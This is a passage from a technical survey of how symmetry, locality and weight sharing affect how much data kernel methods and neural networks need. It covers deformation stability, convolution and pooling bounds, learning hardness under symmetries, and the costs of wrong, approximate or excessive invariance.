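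If we set the unknown constants to 1, a billion examples would give a guaranteed gain of about 1.6, compared with an eventual gain of millions. The estimate is an upper bound on ν, so the real gain could come with far fewer examples. The real gain is at least as large as the gain for shifts, because Φ₂ contains all the shifts and averaging over it with equal weights makes a function exactly shift-invariant. We don't yet know how much the local moves add for training sets of realistic size.

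### How the model differs from real deformations

Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their transformations are closer to local shufflings of pixels than to distortions. A continuous deformation with sup|∇τ| below 1 never changes the order of points along a line. On the ring, only shifts preserve the order of the pixels, so every other local rearrangement in Φ₂ reverses the order of some neighbouring pixels. The value ε = 2 is also well above the limit of 1/2 that the stability theorems for scattering and convolutional kernel networks place on the gradient.

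Permutations also preserve the norm of an image, because they only move its values around, but real deformations generally change it. Stretching a white square of 10 by 10 pixels by 10% in both directions gives a square of 11 by 11, and its norm rises from 10 to 11. Stretching can also create intermediate shades of grey at the edges. The proof requires inputs to stay on the sphere, and Bietti and colleagues name transformations other than permutations as a question for further work.

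They also do not show that any network computes the stable kernel. When d = 20, averaging directly over Φ₂ takes at least 248,080 kernel evaluations for each pair of inputs, and they give no faster method. The kernel has no layers or local filters, so the result does not explain why deep convolutional networks might achieve the saving. Their experiments used only groups, so they did not test the deformation result, even on artificial data. Bietti and Mairal had analysed layered kernels and continuous deformations, but did not derive how many examples stability saves.

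### Later results on continuous deformations

Later statistical work covers continuous deformations, but it addresses how much data a learner needs when images are deformed, rather than how much stability saves. Chen, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber introduced a model for this in *A novel statistical approach to analyze image classification* (2024). Each of two classes has one template, which is a continuous image. Every observed image is a deformed copy of a template, with its brightness rescaled and its values averaged within each pixel of a d by d grid. Here d is the width of the image in pixels, not the total number of pixels. If the deformed versions of the two templates are different enough, aligning the images and copying the label of the nearest training image gives perfect classification with high probability.

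They also analysed a convolutional network with one convolutional layer, max pooling over the whole image and several fully connected layers. Ideally, each filter is a deformed copy of a template. The largest response is then close to 1 when the filter matches the image and lower when the filter belongs to the other class, much as in max filtering. The network's error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, but the proof assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss, which no known algorithm guarantees.

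Kohler and Sänger (2026), in *Learning of deep convolutional neural network image classifiers*, remove this assumption by training many such networks in parallel with a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. They prove that the probability of an error is at most

c (log n)^(3/2) · d² · log d · M (log M)² / √n.

M is the number of deformations needed to approximate every allowed deformation to within about a pixel. Shifts do not count towards M because pooling over the whole image already makes the network insensitive to them. The dimension affects the size of the bound but not the power of n, so quadrupling the number of images n roughly halves the bound at any resolution.

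The bound is still too large. If the deformations are rotations combined with horizontal and vertical scaling, M grows as d³. For images 28 pixels wide, d² times d³ is about 17 million. Even without the logarithms and the constant c, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 3 × 10^16 images. In Kohler and Sänger's experiments, 16 to 256 deformed copies of two templates were enough. In each of four tasks, the best of three network configurations reached a median of zero errors on 100 new images at the larger sample sizes. Leaving the filters and other inner weights at their random starting values made little difference, which suggests that training mostly selected networks that happened to start with useful filters.

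The bound is useless for general deformations. Three numbers are enough to describe rotation and scaling, but covering all deformations with a bounded gradient to within a pixel would require log M to grow as d². Kohler and Sänger also do not compare their network with a less stable one. Their bound rises with M, so it measures the added difficulty of handling more deformations and does not give a saving.

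*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) allows much more general collections of transformations, including nonlinear ones that need not form a group. The goal is a predictor that stays accurate when any transformation in the collection changes the distribution of inputs. The bound on the number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the class formed by combining every predictor with every transformation. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A richer collection of transformations can therefore raise the bound again.

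Even with these results, bounds for continuous deformations do not give a saving factor, and the saving factor of Bietti and colleagues applies only to permutations. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, come closer to practical networks by studying how many examples convolutional networks need on artificial data. The labels in this data are insensitive to discrete versions of smooth deformations because the informative features are sparse, so the features can move without changing the label. They find that the number of examples needed depends on both this sparsity and the hierarchical structure of the data, so their result does not isolate a saving due to stability.

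## Why high-dimensional learning stays hard, and what locality adds

Invariance to a finite group lowers the error without changing the power of n at which it falls. Locality can change that power.

### The slow rate

Suppose that a target is invariant to a finite group but otherwise only Lipschitz. Bietti and colleagues point out that, even with the invariant kernel, the bound on the squared error then falls only as

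n^(−2/(d + 1)).

For d = 100, the exponent is 2/101, or about 0.02. Halving the squared error takes 2^50.5 (about 1.6 × 10^15) times as many examples. Halving the root-mean-square error takes 2^101 times as many, which is consistent with the earlier count of balls in a 100-dimensional cube.

Invariance to cyclic shifts of 100 coordinates reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. If the ordinary kernel needs a million examples to reach some error, the invariant kernel needs 10,000. To halve that error, the ordinary kernel needs 1.6 × 10^21 examples and the invariant kernel 1.6 × 10^19. With equal numbers of examples, this invariance lowers the error bound by only 9%, because 100^(−2/101) is about 0.91. Invariance to all permutations of the 100 coordinates would lower the bound by a factor of about 1,300, but only at sample sizes that nobody could collect.

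The exponent stays the same because the fraction of harmonics that are invariant never falls much below 1/|G|, so the number of invariant harmonics grows with the degree as fast as the total number. Bietti and colleagues' bound for targets stable to small deformations has an exponent of the same form.

Continuous groups raise the exponent because they lower the dimension of the problem, but for images the change is small. Shifts in two directions and rotations in the image plane remove three dimensions. For d = 100, the exponent rises from 2/101 to 2/98, and halving the squared error still takes 5.6 × 10^14 times as many examples.

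### Locality changes the exponent

A much larger improvement is possible if the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a small patch of the input. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, compared the benefit of this locality with the benefit of shift invariance. In their setup, a random function called the teacher produces the labels, and a kernel method called the student learns from them. The input is a sequence of d numbers that wraps around at the ends, and x_i is the patch of t consecutive numbers starting at position i. The teacher has one of two forms:

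f(x) = Σ_i g_i(x_i), which is local, or

f(x) = Σ_i g(x_i), which is local and also invariant to shifts of the patches.

The functions g are random, and a number α_t sets their smoothness. They have at least one derivative if α_t is above 2, and at least two if it is above 4. The student has its own filter size s and smoothness α_s, and may or may not share one function across patches. It fits the training examples exactly, without a ridge penalty.

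Suppose that the student's filter is at least as large as the teacher's, and that the teacher is not too smooth relative to the student (α_t ≤ 2(α_s + s)). For a shift-invariant teacher, the mean squared error then falls as

n^(−α_t/s).

The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent. The table uses an input of 100 numbers and α_t just below 2, which corresponds to roughly the smoothness of a Lipschitz function.

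| Student's filter size s | Exponent | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 1/5 | 32 times |
| 30 | 1/15 | 33,000 times |
| 100 (the whole input) | 1/50 | 1.1 × 10^15 times |

A rough count explains the formula. With n examples, the student learns about n waves, starting with those of lowest frequency. A patch of s numbers has about K^s waves with frequencies up to K, so with n examples the student learns frequencies up to about n^(1/s). The part of the teacher above frequency K has a mean square of about K^(−α_t). Substituting n^(1/s) for K gives n^(−α_t/s).

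The exponent does not depend on the teacher's filter size t because the student's kernel is fixed before training. If the teacher uses patches of 3 numbers and the student patches of 10, most of the student's waves are irrelevant, but the kernel cannot select the useful ones. If the student's filter is smaller than the teacher's, the student cannot represent the target, and its error stops falling no matter how much data it gets.

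Weight sharing instead reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor. A student without it has a separate copy of every wave for each patch, so with N patches it learns only about n/N waves per patch. Its error falls as (n/N)^(−α_t/s), so it needs N times as many examples as the student with weight sharing to reach any given accuracy. This is the familiar saving equal to the size of the group.

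Favero and colleagues derived these exponents with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. They also derived exponents for a ridge penalty that shrinks as n grows, using a rigorous theorem and the assumption that the waves behave like Gaussian variables. These exponents are smaller but still independent of d. With s = 3 and α_t = α_s = 1, for example, the exponent is below 1/8 instead of 1/3. In their simulations, the error fell at the faster, ridgeless rate, and the prediction already held with a few hundred to a thousand examples. On CIFAR-10, local kernels with smaller filters also improved faster as the training set grew.

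For the best convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Favero and colleagues cite measured exponents between 0.3 and 0.5. With these exponents, halving the error takes between 4 and 10 times as much data. A generic Lipschitz function of as many pixels as these images contain would give an exponent very close to zero, but the measurements do not show that locality is the reason for the difference.

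Their model also relates to deformations, because an image might consist of several small features, and moving any of them deforms the image without changing its label. Favero and colleagues expect a convolutional network to learn such a task at a rate set by its filter size, while a fully connected network would suffer from the curse of dimensionality if there were many features. But a plain sum over patches cannot express a relation between distant parts of an image. It also leaves out hierarchy, in which large features consist of smaller ones. Deep networks can learn this structure layer by layer, according to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023).

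### Combining locality with pooling

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, made a rigorous comparison for simpler inputs, sequences of d values that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their local kernel compares patches of q consecutive values. With d = 30 and q = 10, the functions it can represent span 15,361 dimensions, while the functions of the whole input span about 1.07 billion. For a Lipschitz target, they give a rate of n^(−O(1/q)) for the local kernel and n^(−O(1/d)) for a kernel that reads the whole input.

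They also let d and q grow with the number of examples, as Mei and colleagues did for invariant kernels. For a shift-invariant target of degree 3, such as the sum of x_i x_(i+1) x_(i+2) over all positions, the table gives the order of the number of examples each kernel needs.

| Kernel | Order of examples | d = 30, q = 10 | d = 1,000, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input, no pooling | d³ | 27,000 | 1 billion |
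| Whole input, pooling over all positions | d² | 900 | 1 million |
| Patches, no pooling | dq² | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Patches, pooling over 5 positions | dq²/5 | 600 | 20,000 |
| Patches, pooling over all positions | q² | 100 | 100 |

Whether locality or invariance alone saves more examples depends on the dimension d and the patch size q. For a target of degree 3, using patches saves more than pooling over all positions whenever q² is less than d, which is the case at d = 1,000 but not at d = 30. Only the kernel with both properties needs a number of examples that does not depend on d. Misiakiewicz and Mei simulated all five kernels at d = 30, and the errors dropped in the predicted order and near the predicted sample sizes.

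Pooling over a few positions gives only approximate invariance. It makes a function easier to learn if small shifts of the input change the function's value little, and harder if they change it a lot. When Misiakiewicz and Mei gave neighbouring terms of the cubic target opposite signs, local pooling raised the error and pooling over all positions made learning impossible.

The high-dimensional analysis, which simplifies the pooling to separate blocks, finds that pooling reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the pooling width ω. For a fixed dimension, the bound guarantees only a factor of ω^(1/α), where α describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. Bietti and colleagues' guarantee for small deformations is weakened in the same way.

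### Networks trained by gradient descent

Misiakiewicz and Mei quote accuracies on CIFAR-10 of about 90% for the best convolutional kernels, which use fixed features, and 99% for the best convolutional networks, which learn their features.

It is difficult to prove that one trained network needs more data than another. A wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional network by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. A proof that the fully connected network needs more examples must therefore show that its training does not find those weights.

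*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a symmetry of training. If a fully connected network starts from Gaussian random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent, rotating all training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged, apart from randomness in the starting weights. "Rotating" here means mixing the d input values with one another, not turning a picture.

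They illustrate the consequence with inputs that have one nonzero value, either +1 or −1, whose sign is the label. Because of the rotation symmetry, the prediction for a test input depends only on its inner products with the training inputs. If no training input has its nonzero value in the same place as the test input, those inner products are all zero for either label, so the network's prediction is no better than chance. With d/2 examples, at least half of the places are unseen, so the error is at least 25%. A convolutional network that multiplies every value by one shared weight and adds the results can learn the task from a single example.

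Their main result has a larger gap. Each input is d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on whether its first or second half has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional architecture needs a number that does not grow with d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, d² is about 9.4 million. Li and colleagues also trained networks to decide which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks did consistently better on both random inputs and CIFAR-10 images.

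The rotation argument does not cover Adam and AdaGrad, two popular training methods that adapt the step size for each weight. For these, Li and colleagues use the weaker fact that reordering the input coordinates does not affect training. They prove a gap on a different task, between needing on the order of d examples and needing a constant number.

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing on a task that resembles finding an object, which neither gap does. Each input has k patches of m numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Gaussian noise covers the whole input. A locally connected network, which reads patches but has separate weights for each, falls between a fully connected network and a convolutional one. The table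 omits constants, logarithms and the effect of the noise level.

| Network | Order of examples | 64 patches of 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most k + m | 128 |
| Locally connected | at least km, at most k(k + m) | 4,096 to 8,192 |
| Fully connected | at least k²m | 262,144 |

A fully connected network has to find the patches and learn the pattern separately in each one, and each of these tasks multiplies the data needed by k. Locality removes the need to find the patches, and weight sharing removes the need to learn the pattern k times. In the example, the bounds guarantee that each property reduces the data needed at least 32-fold. Lahoti and colleagues believe that the k in k + m comes from their analysis of gradient descent, not from the difficulty of the task.

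Locality reduces the data needed only by a factor in Lahoti and colleagues' model, while in Favero and colleagues' model it changes the exponent. The results are compatible because the targets differ. Lahoti and colleagues' network has to learn one pattern of m numbers, which is not exponentially hard for any of the three designs, whereas Favero and colleagues' student network has to learn an arbitrary rough function of each patch.

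Data augmentation can replace weight sharing in trained networks too. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) studied how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs to find a relevant feature when the symmetry has r transformations. Sharing weights reduced that number by a factor of r, and so did averaging the loss over all r transformed copies of each example.

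### An exact comparison during training

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, follow the whole course of training instead of bounding its result. Their inputs have a fixed number P of positions and a very large number D of features at each position, as in the deeper layers of a convolutional network, which have many channels per position. The teacher is a convolutional network that applies one filter to k_t neighbouring positions at a time, passes each result through an S-shaped function and adds up the outputs from all P positions.

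One student is a convolutional network, and the other is a locally connected network that reads the same positions with separate weights. Their filters cover k_s positions, where k_s is at least k_t. Both learn by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. For large D, a small set of differential equations describes the training exactly. The equations already match simulations at D = 1,000.

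If the positions are uncorrelated, a locally connected network needs exactly P times as many examples as a convolutional network to reach the same error, at every stage of training. This is because each example corrects the convolutional network's shared filter from all P positions, but corrects each of the locally connected network's separate filters from only one. The result holds even when the training steps are large enough for random noise to matter. Earlier results gave bounds or rates for large samples, whereas this is an equality between two complete learning curves.

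Locality has a smaller effect in this model. A convolutional student whose filter is the same size as the teacher's needs on the order of D examples. A student whose filter is larger than necessary needs on the order of D log D. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically for filters of up to P − 2 positions, and have not proved it.

The delay arises because the teacher's filter fits in several places inside the student's larger one. If the teacher reads one position and the student reads three, the student can reproduce the teacher perfectly by putting its weight on the left, middle or right position. Early in training it weights left and right almost equally, and its error stays on a plateau. The only difference between the two is a small random imbalance in the starting weights, of order 1/√D. This imbalance grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to log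 D to become large.

Favero and colleagues found that an oversized filter increases the number of examples needed far more than it does in Mori and Weber's model, probably because a kernel cannot change its features, whereas a trained network can learn to ignore the extra positions. Mori and Weber's teacher is also easy to detect, because its S-shaped function has a linear part that gives gradient descent a signal from the start. For functions without a linear part, Mori and Weber expect even a filter of the right size to need more than order D examples.

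### When positions are correlated

Neighbouring regions of a photograph tend to look alike, so it is unrealistic to assume that positions are independent. Mori and Weber also consider a case where every pair of positions has the same correlation c. With c = 0.5, four positions, no label noise and equal learning rates, the locally connected network learned faster than the convolutional one, even without an adjustment for the factor P.

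Correlation also affects the error that remains after long training when the labels are noisy. For a small learning rate η, noise variance σ² and a teacher whose weights have mean square T, the remaining error of the locally connected network is

ησ²P / (π√(1 + 2T)),

and that of the convolutional network is larger by

ησ²P(P − 1)c / (π√((1 + T)² − T²c²)).

With T = 1 and c = 0.5, the convolutional network's remaining error is 3.2 times as large for 6 positions and 29 times as large for 64. A shared filter has the same error at every position, and on correlated inputs the resulting errors tend to have the same sign and add up. Separate filters have independent errors, so these partly cancel.

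However, equal learning rates are not a fair basis for choosing between the two networks, because their best rates differ. Mori and Weber also gave each network the constant learning rate that minimised its error at the end of a training run of a given length. The locally connected network then had the lower error after short runs with strong correlation, and the convolutional network did after long runs. In the early phase of training, the run length at which the advantage switches is roughly proportional to c. The convolutional network's best rate is lower at every positive c, and because the remaining error is proportional to the learning rate η, the lower rate makes up for this network's greater sensitivity to noise.

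Weight sharing therefore keeps its advantage given enough training and a suitable learning rate, but with correlation the advantage is no longer exactly a factor of P. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, because their correlations weaken with distance, while those in the model are equal for all pairs. The model also uses each example only once, so it leaves out the overfitting that can occur when a network trains repeatedly on a limited dataset.

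### Symmetry and the cost of computation

Even when the examples are enough to determine the target, finding it may take too much computation. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that a known symmetry does not, in general, remove this obstacle for small neural networks.

These results are statistical-query lower bounds, which show how many queries an algorithm must make if it can learn about the data only through approximate averages, such as the average of the label times some function of the input. Gradient descent learns this way because a gradient is an average over the data. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 examples, so a bound that requires extremely precise estimates also implies a huge amount of data.

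The simplest case concerns all functions that assign one of two labels to a string of d bits and are invariant to a group G. If each answer may be off by 0.1, learning them takes at least

0.01 × 2^(d − 1) / |G|

queries. For 100 bits without any symmetry, this is about 6.3 × 10^27. Invariance to the 100 cyclic shifts reduces it to 6.3 × 10^25. As with the slow rate, dividing by the size of the group barely helps against exponential growth. A large enough group can make the problem easy: a function invariant to all permutations depends only on how many bits are 1, and the bound is then only of order √d.

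The set of all invariant functions is much larger than the set that a small network can represent, but Kiani and colleagues prove similar bounds for networks:

- For graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by links and are invariant to the order of the nodes, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of nodes or with the number of features per node. One layer that passes information between nodes is enough.
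- For networks with a single convolutional layer and about as many filters as input values, learning takes either exponentially many queries or answers of extreme precision.
- For some networks that become invariant by averaging over selected transformations, or by sorting the input first, the cost grows faster than any power of the input size.

In the hard graph functions, the label depends on whether the number of nodes with certain numbers of links is odd or even, and the learner does not know which numbers of links matter. These functions are hard to learn because a nearly correct guess is almost uncorrelated with the label, so the learner cannot tell from the averages that the guess is close.

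In a small experiment, a graph network could not fit its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes each. A convolutional network fitted 500 training examples of 50 values each but failed on new ones. Both networks had more parameters than the task required.

Some of these obstacles are specific to gradient descent on squared error. Kiani and colleagues consider polynomials that have few terms and do not change when any input changes sign. For degree 5 and d = 100 inputs, an algorithm that can query only averages of the label times a function of the input needs on the order of 100^5, or 10 billion, queries. An algorithm that builds the polynomial step by step, and can also query averages of other functions of the label, needs a number of queries that grows as d² log d per term, or about 46,000 per term here, ignoring constants.

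These worst-case bounds show that each class contains functions that are hard to learn, but not that recognising objects in photographs is one of them. Kiani and colleagues infer that natural data are unlikely to behave like an arbitrary function from these classes. A guarantee of efficient learning therefore needs a further assumption about the target function, such as Mori and Weber's single filter with a linear part.

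## When the assumed invariance is wrong or too strong

The savings derived so far require the target to have the symmetry that the model assumes. If the target lacks that symmetry, an invariant model keeps some error no matter how much data it is trained on.

### A wrong symmetry

Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give both the same label. Suppose that a dataset contains only these two digits and that every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. Each orbit then consists of a 6 and its matching 9, and the classifier can label only one of them correctly. If 60% of the examples in each orbit are 6s, its best choice is to always answer "6", which gives an error of 40%.

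The same reasoning applies to any number of classes. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an invariant classifier's error is at least the total probability of all images whose label differs from the most common label in their orbit. A flexible enough invariant model can reach this lower bound. For squared error, the best single prediction for an orbit is the mean of its targets, so the minimum error is the average variance of the target within orbits.

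A network that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from an upside-down 9. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data, and the network can get at most half of them right, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. It was 92.5% accurate, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network, and recognised only 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s. They suspect that it slightly exceeded the 90% limit because a 9 is not exactly an upside-down 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, its accuracy on 2s was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

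A symmetry can hold for some images and fail for others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced three categories for whole tasks, which Wang and colleagues apply to each image x and transformation g separately. For an invariant model, they are:

- Correct: g·x also occurs in the data and has the same label as x.
- Incorrect: g·x occurs in the data but has a different label.
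- Extrinsic: g·x never occurs in the data.

Invariance to a half-turn is correct for a 0, which remains a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

Only cases where the symmetry is incorrect raise the minimum possible error. The 2022 paper suggested that extrinsic symmetry might help learning, but Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm. In a version of their example, the points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) belong to one class, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) to the other. The third coordinate alone separates the classes. A linear classifier that is invariant to flipping the sign of that coordinate cannot use it, and no straight line separates the classes in the first two coordinates. The symmetry contradicts no label, because the flipped points never occur, and a nonlinear invariant classifier could still get all four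 points right.

The same effect appeared in a simulated robot task. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey. A network equivariant to mirror reflection could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, while an ordinary network succeeded in 99.5%.

### An approximate symmetry

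Many symmetries are only slightly wrong, and then the size of the training set determines whether imposing them helps. Elesedy and Zaidi's linear regression setting shows this exactly. Averaging the fitted function over the group lowers the expected error by σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1), where dim A counts the independent linear functions that the averaging removes. If the target is not quite invariant, averaging also removes part of the target. Let b² be the mean square of that part, which is also the floor on the squared error. Averaging then helps only if the variance it removes is larger than b², that is, if

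n < d + 1 + σ² · dim A / b².

Suppose the inputs are 16 by 16 images and the target is nearly unchanged when left and right are swapped. The 256 pixels form 128 mirrored pairs, so dim A is 128. With σ² = 1 and b² = 0.1, the break-even point is 1,537 examples.

| Examples n | Error beyond the noise, no averaging | Error beyond the noise, with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
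| 1,537 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

If b² is only 0.01, the break-even point rises to 13,057, so a small violation of the symmetry can be harmless at the sample sizes where the saving matters most.

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, prove a bound with the same trade-off for much more general models. Let λ be the share of a group's transformations under which the model is symmetric. When the symmetry is exact for those transformations and nλ is large enough, the part of their bound that depends on λ has the form

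C² λ^(2/D) + C₁ / √(nλ),

where D is the dimension of the group. The first term is the bias: a model with more symmetry may be less able to fit the target. The second is the error due to limited data, which falls as λ rises. As n grows, the second term matters less, so the value of λ that minimises the bound falls.

However, C depends on how quickly the target varies, not on how far it is from being symmetric. The bias term is therefore positive even for a perfectly symmetric target, for which imposing full symmetry would add no bias. The bound supports the general trade-off, but practitioners cannot use it to decide how much symmetry to impose. Petrache and Trivedi expect the best λ to become interpretable only in bounds for specific tasks.

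*Certified World Models* (2026) measures a crossover of this kind as the symmetry weakens. The models predict motion in a simulated bowl-shaped potential, and are trained on one wedge of the plane and tested on the full circle. When the bowl is perfectly round, the rotation-equivariant model's error outside the wedge is 68 to 320 times lower than the ordinary model's. Stretching the bowl in one direction breaks the symmetry, and the equivariant model's error then rises smoothly. It remains more accurate than the ordinary model until the measured symmetry violation reaches about 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the random seed.

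One way to avoid choosing in advance is to encourage a symmetry without enforcing it. The most common method is data augmentation, according to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026). Another is to add an unconstrained part to each equivariant layer and learn its weight during training. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) propose a version in which this weight converges to a value no larger than a constant times the distance between the data distribution and its symmetrised version, so the unconstrained part disappears if the data are exactly symmetric.

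They tested this on ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes in 40 classes, with 300 points per shape. When all shapes had a standard orientation, a strictly rotation-invariant network was 68% accurate and the relaxed one was 90% accurate. But relaxation also raised accuracy from 68% to 80% when every shape had a random orientation, a case where rotation invariance is the correct assumption. So the gain on the aligned shapes probably does not all come from using their orientation.

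The second result suggests that strict constraints can make training harder. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) asks whether relaxing a constraint can help even when the final solution should be perfectly equivariant. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues cite conjectures that the constraint can trap training in poor regions of the parameter space. The sample-complexity theorems for kernels do not cover this difficulty, because kernel ridge regression always finds its best solution.

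### Too much invariance

A network can also learn to ignore changes that do alter the label, even if nobody built that invariance in. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that can run backwards and whose output contains as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. They also used gradient descent to find similar failures in an ordinary ResNet.

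Any network that reduces many thousands of pixel values to 1,000 scores must give some different images the same scores. Surprisingly, these include images that people would readily assign to another class.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which doesn't require a network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough to predict the class. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but got 74% of test digits wrong when the extra pixel was missing. When background textures revealed the class in training and were shuffled at test time, its error was 88%. They also trained the invertible network with an objective that discourages information about the class in the numbers the classifier ignores. This reduced the network's error from 57% to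 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in networks deliberately trained to be insensitive. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network err, and a common defence is to train the network to keep its prediction constant within some pixel distance of each image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, they argue that no single distance works, because pixel distance does not measure how much an image's meaning changes.

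The copy of the handwritten 1 shifted two pixels to the right is about 6.3 away from the original, but a blank image is only about 4.5 away. A classifier that gives the same label to every image within 6.3 of the original will label the shifted copy correctly, but it will also call the blank image a 1. If the radius is below 4.5, the classifier can give the blank image a different label, but it is no longer guaranteed to label the shifted copy correctly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

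One defended network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, it would keep its original, correct label under any change of at most 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee was valid, but some changes within that limit turn one digit into another, so the network's label should have changed too. On 100 images from an automated attack, the network's labels matched those of human labellers 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, they matched only 12% of the time.

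Among the automated examples that changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while the defended networks tested agreed on 8% to 27%. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one. MNIST was then the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes, so the experiment does not show how severe the problem is for photographs.

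Insensitivity to pixel changes can also have the opposite effect inside a network. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that it is hard to find two images with different meanings to which a robust network gives nearly the same class scores. This finding is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns scores across all images, while the earlier result concerns final decisions near a given image.

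Shifts do not count as large changes under stability to deformations, but assuming this stability also conflicts with the labels if the permitted deformations are large enough to turn a 1 into a 7.

### Position as a useful cue

Full shift invariance discards an object's position, even though position can help identify the object. In photographs, the sky tends to be at the top and sofas near the bottom. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that convolutional networks can use position even with pooling over the whole image, which should discard it.

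The information about position comes from the image borders. For example, a filter might copy every value one pixel to the left. If the output has the same size as the input, a bright pixel in the first column disappears, while one in the last column stays in the image. The maximum over the whole output is then 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it depends on the pixel's position. In a deep network, this effect reaches far from the border. A ResNet-18 could still tell the top left from the bottom right when the image had an extra 128-pixel margin. No point in a standard 224-pixel image is that far from a border, since the maximum distance is 112 pixels.

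Networks may use position even when it is misleading. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small network to classify images by whether a red block was left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The network's accuracy was 99.8% on similar test images but 8.4% when the two classes swapped vertical positions. Enlarging each layer's output so that nothing was lost at the border gave 89.7% accuracy in both tests.

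On ImageNet with 50 images per class, the same change raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1%. With all the training images, the two versions performed about equally. This matches what the trade-off predicts for a slightly wrong symmetry, except that shift invariance did not become harmful. Kayhan and van Gemert add that a network should use position where it truly distinguishes the classes.

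In later measurements, strict shift invariance lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) started from a network almost exactly invariant to shifts that wrap around the edges, and added a signal that marks each position.

| Position signal | Accuracy | Accuracy on randomly shifted images |
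|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| In training only, fading to zero | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| In training and testing | 71.4% | 70.3% |

Using position throughout gained 0.8 points, but a network that returned to strict invariance before testing kept 0.5 points of that gain. Most of the apparent loss from strict invariance therefore seems to come from harder training, and only about 0.3 points from losing position as a cue, although these are averages of just two runs. Orientation was a stronger cue in their test on ModelNet40. A network that received each shape's orientation was 88.0% accurate, compared with 83.7% for a strictly equivariant one, but its accuracy fell to 14.8% when the shapes were rotated further and its input did not include those rotations.

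Limiting the invariance can avoid much of the loss. Pooling over windows of 32 pixels still leaves a 7 by 7 grid of positions in a 224-pixel image, which is enough to tell the sky from the floor. If digits rotate by at most 60 degrees in either direction, an upright 6 and an upright 9 never turn into the same image. Petrache and Trivedi use this range as an example of partial symmetry. They note that a digit already tilted by 20 degrees leaves the range if it turns another 50, so the permitted rotations depend on the image.

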